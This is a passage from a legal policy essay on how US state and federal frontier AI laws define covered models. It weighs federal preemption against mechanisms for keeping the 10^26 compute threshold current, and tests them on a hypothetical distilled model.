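Congress could override the states on this question. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, proposed a narrower measure that would bar states for three years from establishing, continuing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this would have affected the three frontier laws most.

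The draft kept the 10^26 threshold but exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from its frontier duties, so it would have left out the laboratory with $5 billion and no sales. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, describes the changes. The bill dropped the revenue floor, so every developer above 10^26 operations would have to file basic reports. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have heavier duties, and a top tier of roughly five companies would have the heaviest. Counting spending makes it harder for a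 rich laboratory to avoid the heavier duties by selling little, although one with no sales would still have to file only the basic reports. The sponsors' summary listed all three state laws among those the bill would override, but only for transparency, audits and incident reporting.

The post also asks the sponsors to reverse the bill's "compute-threshold dial so it can be lowered, rather than increased". As introduced, the bill apparently let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. That would suit someone who worries about the law covering too many companies. But it would not help officials address a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations, and the states would have lost the power to require reports on that model. Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom, who supported the bill, said in a release collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them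 in place won't work", yet the bill would apparently have prevented officials from lowering the threshold.

Preemption wouldn't erase the shared text from state codes. Under the June draft's three-year limit, the state laws would have become enforceable again with the same threshold, unless legislators had changed it in the meantime, which the ban on establishing such laws might have prevented. If the compute needed for the same capability fell by two-thirds each year, the threshold would be 27 times too high after three years for anyone who wanted it to track a fixed danger.

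Permanent preemption would leave only one definition to repair, but Congress might not repair it, since it left the autodialer definition alone for thirty years. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nothing in the July bill tied the preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the state laws could remain blocked with nothing in their place.

Hashim and colleagues report that by December three serious frontier bills were before Congress: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of them would preempt stronger state laws, and none has passed. If Congress enacted a bill of this kind with a different definition, developers would face that definition alongside the three state ones. The states might then move toward the federal text, because California must favor a federal definition in its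 yearly review where that definition fits the purposes of SB 53.

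## Ways to keep a legal definition current

If legislators expect a definition to go out of date, they can include in the law a way to update it. They can order regular reviews, let an official amend the definition, refer to a text that someone else maintains, or set an expiry date. They can also try to reduce the need for changes by defining models by their capabilities or effects, regulating companies instead of models, or leaving AI undefined. When twenty states copy a law, it matters whether they copy the updating clause and whether their definitions then change together.

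### Mandatory review

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The clause, which the department reproduces on its consultation page, gives each definition a purpose. For example, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. The department has to favor definitions that are simple, predictable and verifiable. It also has to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and comments from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies.

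The department collected those comments through a web form with a field for each definition and reviewed only those that arrived before June 1, 2026. Its first report is due on January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks reports to the legislature, lists the report as annual with no end date and showed none filed as of August 2026.

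Only the legislature can act on the report. If the department recommends a new threshold and legislators pass an ordinary bill in 2027, the change will take effect in January 2028, more than four years after President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold. The clause ensures only that legislators receive advice, although *From Veto to Victory*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, says the review ensures that the law stays current. Even so, no official had a comparable duty to raise the autodialer definition with Congress during its thirty years in force.

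Illinois legislators considered a similar clause but passed a weaker one. SB 3312, summarized in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions and recommend updates, but it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May. SB 315, which became law, doesn't require a review of the definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text only requires that a yearly report on safety incidents, starting in 2029, include "recommended updates to this Act, if any", so the agency could comply without recommending any.

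Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) warned California in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that legislators would probably leave out updating mechanisms unless somebody championed them. Copying makes the problem worse. Suppose each state copies the most recent law, keeps its review clause nine times in ten, and never restores a clause that the previous state dropped. On average, about nine of twenty states, counting the first, would have the clause (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 8.8). If the other nineteen all copied the first state directly, about eighteen would have it. Even if all twenty states kept the clause, twenty agencies would study the same question and advise twenty legislatures, which might not agree.

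### Delegation to an official

A legislature can also let an official change the definition without a new law, as the EU did in Article 51(3) of its AI Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that the European Commission can amend the act's compute threshold and add benchmarks as algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also decide that a particular model below the threshold poses systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A change to the threshold applies in every member state at once unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments block it.

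California nearly gave its attorney general a power of this kind. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general would have replaced the 10^26 definition by regulation in 2027. If smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could not have extended the definition to them and could only have proposed a solution to the legislature.

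By September legislators had removed the power. They gave the Department of Technology nearly the same criteria but only let it advise, and the final review clause omits dangerous developers behind the frontier. In its March draft report, the governor's expert group had called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", as quoted by BCLP.

Giving California's attorney general the power to update the definition was a reason for caution, because the same official would have enforced the law and so would have decided both whom it covered and whom to sue. The usual complaint about unaccountable officials is weaker in California, where the attorney general is elected. Weil and colleagues suggest limiting such a power with a purpose clause, which could restrict updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk.

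New York's case is less clear. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists updating definitions among the tasks of the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes only a general authority to adopt rules that implement the act "as needed". Bullock and colleagues point out that a regulation can usually clarify a definition in a statute but not override it. A general authority would therefore let the office explain how to count training operations, but probably not change the 10^26 threshold. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would require the office to review certain regulations every year and update them for "technical advancements in frontier models".

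Officials can usually act faster than legislatures, though they can still fall behind the technology. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years, according to Bullock and colleagues. They also describe the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon exceeded the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". An official who can change only the threshold can't fix a definition that uses the wrong measure.

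*Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to federal agencies, weakened the agencies' power over definitions, but by less than Cavello and colleagues suggest. Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term, but relying on an implied power has become riskier. Bullock and colleagues give the example of a 2010 rule in which the Department of Energy counted motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court upheld the rule by deferring to the department, but Congress had never expressly told the department to define the term, so the same rule might well fail today. *Loper Bright* doesn't govern how state courts review state agencies.

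If twenty states copied this remedy, twenty officials could set different thresholds. Large developers would in practice have to plan for the lowest, because each law applies to any model available in the state. States that copied the definition without the power to update it would keep the threshold of 10^26.

### Incorporation by reference

States can keep their definitions of a term consistent by referring to the same outside text, as later federal texts did with the 2018 defense list. A static reference adopts the outside text as it stood on a particular date, while a dynamic reference also includes later amendments.

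SB 315 refers to Illinois's law on digital voices and likenesses without giving a date. If courts treat the reference as dynamic, legislators who amend that law's definition to deal with cloned voices will also amend a law about catastrophic risk, possibly without noticing.

If nineteen other states referred dynamically to California's definition of a frontier model, one bill in Sacramento would update all twenty laws. No state could forget to update its own, and companies would have only one definition to follow. But legislators whom voters in the other nineteen states didn't elect would control the definition, and any mistake they made would also take effect in all twenty states. Some state courts reject dynamic references to another government's law as an improper transfer of legislative power. A static reference avoids that objection but goes out of date just as copied text does.

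Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains how the three frontier laws use outside standards in a more limited way. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is about as strict as the state's own requirements, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Meeting that standard satisfies the state law, and failing to do so violates it. California and New York allow this only for reporting safety incidents, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits.

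Illinois accepts a broader range of federal documents but sets stricter conditions for them. The engrossed text, read literally, requires a federal document to cover all three of incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits. A strict federal reporting rule that didn't cover audits wouldn't qualify, even for the reporting requirement.

These clauses let some of a developer's duties follow federal law, but they don't change who counts as a frontier developer or which models the state's definition covers.

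Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would accept compliance with a "substantially similar" safety framework from another state. A developer with a comparable safety protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. If twenty states accepted similar frameworks from one another, a developer could comply with all twenty by following the least demanding law that still counted as similar, and a stricter definition in one state would accomplish little.

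### Expiry dates

Normally, people who want to change a definition have to pass a bill. If the definition has an expiry date, those who want to keep it have to act instead. Under ALEC's model AI act, the whole law expires after one year.

SB 1047 and the July 2025 version of SB 53 set definitions to expire on January 1, 2027, when an official's regulation would replace them. But both had a fallback that kept the old definition in force if the official hadn't adopted a replacement by then. A fallback makes the date little more than a reminder, but without one the law's duties could suddenly apply to nobody, and companies that disliked the law would only have to prevent a vote.

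A law can also be written to end when a specified event occurs. SB 3444 would "no longer apply" once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. The bill doesn't specify how much overlap is enough, so a federal rule on risk assessments alone might arguably end the whole act, including parts with no federal equivalent.

Among these remedies, a shared expiry date is the best way to make many legislatures reconsider at once. One of the main causes of lock-in is that the first state to change its definition gives up the benefits of a common one, and with a shared date no state would have to go first. But a date that suits one state's law may not suit a law that takes effect later. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on January 1, 2027, the day the July version of SB 53 would have retired its definition. A state that copied that date would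 have started with an expired definition, and choosing a different date would have lost the coordination.

### Capabilities and effects

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 contained a test designed to update itself. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. Developers were to judge performance by common benchmarks. As training became more efficient, the compute needed to meet the test would have fallen without a new vote or regulation. Legislators later replaced this test with the $100 million cost floor, which guards against covering too many models rather than too few.

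However, this standard might have required developers to compare their models with 2024 models that nobody had released. Bullock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had trained the most capable models of the time with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, and no model crossed 10^26 until 2025.

Capability tests also generally can't be run until developers have trained the model. A clause that doesn't name a benchmark leaves a lot to judgment. States could keep identical wording for years and still cover different models because their officials relied on different tests.

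Bullock and colleagues discuss another kind of self-updating definition, based on how well regulators understand a model. The federal Toxic Substances Control Act does something similar for chemicals, treating one as "new" if it isn't on an official list of substances already made in the United States. Under a rule like this for AI, models would leave the frontier category as their risks became familiar. But somebody would have to decide when a model was familiar enough, so the rule would still partly depend on delegation. If many states adopted it, they could easily end up with different lists.

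Definitions based on effects, like the one in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, need fewer updates. They work well for rules about hiring or lending, where the decision itself triggers the duty. They are much less suited to catastrophic risks, because a law that applied only after a model had caused a disaster could not prevent it.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on researching and developing broadly capable AI. They argue that the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology, and that legislators find those changes easier to follow.

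One of their examples is o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Company-based rules would have covered it because OpenAI made it. They could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a powerful training method or sabotage by an employee.

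Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that states with the same compute threshold would apply it in the same way. States could disagree about whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or whether to include compute spent on generating artificial training data. A model could then be a frontier model in one state but not in another, even though the statutory words were identical. A test based on spending should vary less between states, although accountants could still disagree about what counts as AI research.

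They also reject capability as the trigger for a law, because if discovering a dangerous ability brings a model under regulation, its developer has a reason not to look for one. A company that is already regulated because of its spending has no such reason.

A company could try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. SB 53 deals with the problem by including affiliates in its revenue test.

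The more serious objection is that dangerous models may become cheap to build. If a small company can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion test will miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they don't have a very good answer to this. They expect that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. That is plausible, but it leaves the small company unregulated.

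A dollar figure can become outdated too. A company that spends $125 million this year and doubles its spending annually will reach $1 billion in three years, whether or not it is near the frontier by then. The sample clause also has to say what kind of research counts, and it does so by describing models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which brings back much of the vagueness of the 2018 defense list. If twenty states copied the clause, they would begin with nearly the same list of companies, but each legislature would have to update the figure separately.

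### Leaving AI undefined

In the closing essay of Cavello and colleagues' handbook, Nicholas Garcia recommends that legislators first ask whether they need to define AI at all. Discrimination, deception, unsafe products and invasions of privacy are older than modern AI. A law against the harm itself doesn't have to specify the technology, so changes in the technology can't make it outdated. New York's 2023 ban on intimate deepfakes is written this way. Such a law doesn't require anyone to decide what AI is, whereas ALEC's model act does, because it uses the term "AI" without defining it.

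Garcia's own examples show that leaving out one technical term isn't enough, because a law's duties can contain assumptions about technology even if its definitions look neutral. Early American telecommunications law assumed that communication meant voice calls over dedicated circuits, so data networks were hard to classify when they appeared. Early internet copyright law assumed that a central company could remove material after a complaint, which suited large platforms better than file-sharing between individuals.

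Garcia accepts that definitions are often unavoidable. Frontier-model laws are a clear case, because a legislature that wants certain developers to publish safety plans before anything goes wrong has to say which developers it means.

Twenty states that took this approach would have no AI definition to update, so they wouldn't need a clause for updating it. But their laws on discrimination, fraud and product safety already differ, so companies wouldn't get a uniform rule.

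### A distilled model under the seven remedies

Suppose a startup with $20 million in yearly revenue trains the 70-billion-parameter "student" from the earlier distillation example, using about a sixteenth of the threshold compute, and the student is nearly as good as its frontier "teacher" at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The three state frontier laws probably don't cover it.

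| Remedy | What it would do about the startup's model |
|---|---|
| Yearly review | Nothing until legislators act. California's department could recommend covering distilled models, but the clause aims at developers "at the frontier" |
| Delegation | The European Commission could designate the model individually. California's attorney general, under the July 2025 text, could only have proposed legislation |
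| Incorporation by reference | Cover it only if the outside text does |
| Expiry date | Give legislators an occasion to add it, but not cover it in the meantime |
| Capability test | Probably cover it under the broad definition in Biden's order, which mentions automated discovery of vulnerabilities. SB 1047's May 2024 test is less certain |
| Company test | Miss the startup, but cover the same model if a company above the $1 billion line had trained it |
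| No definition of AI | Leave computer-crime and liability law to deal with any harm, with no duties before release |

It is unclear how SB 1047's test would apply to the startup's model, because the test asked what performance one could expect from the *amount of compute* used. The startup could argue that its model's abilities came from the larger model's outputs instead. A court might reject that argument, but the drafters had in mind more efficient training, not one model learning from another.

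Lowering the compute threshold far enough to cover this model would be a poor solution. At about 6 × 10^24, the threshold would also cover ordinary models of the same size that weren't distilled from a frontier model and posed much less risk. New York's original clause on distilled models was better targeted, but the act's $100 million spending test would still have exempted the startup. Legislators would have to restore the clause without that test, which an official who could change only the compute threshold couldn't do.

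Officials would also have to find out that the model was dangerous. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold. Even that encouragement doesn't cover the startup, because it isn't a frontier developer. California's Department of Technology may therefore have little evidence about the models that the current definition leaves out when it writes its yearly recommendations.
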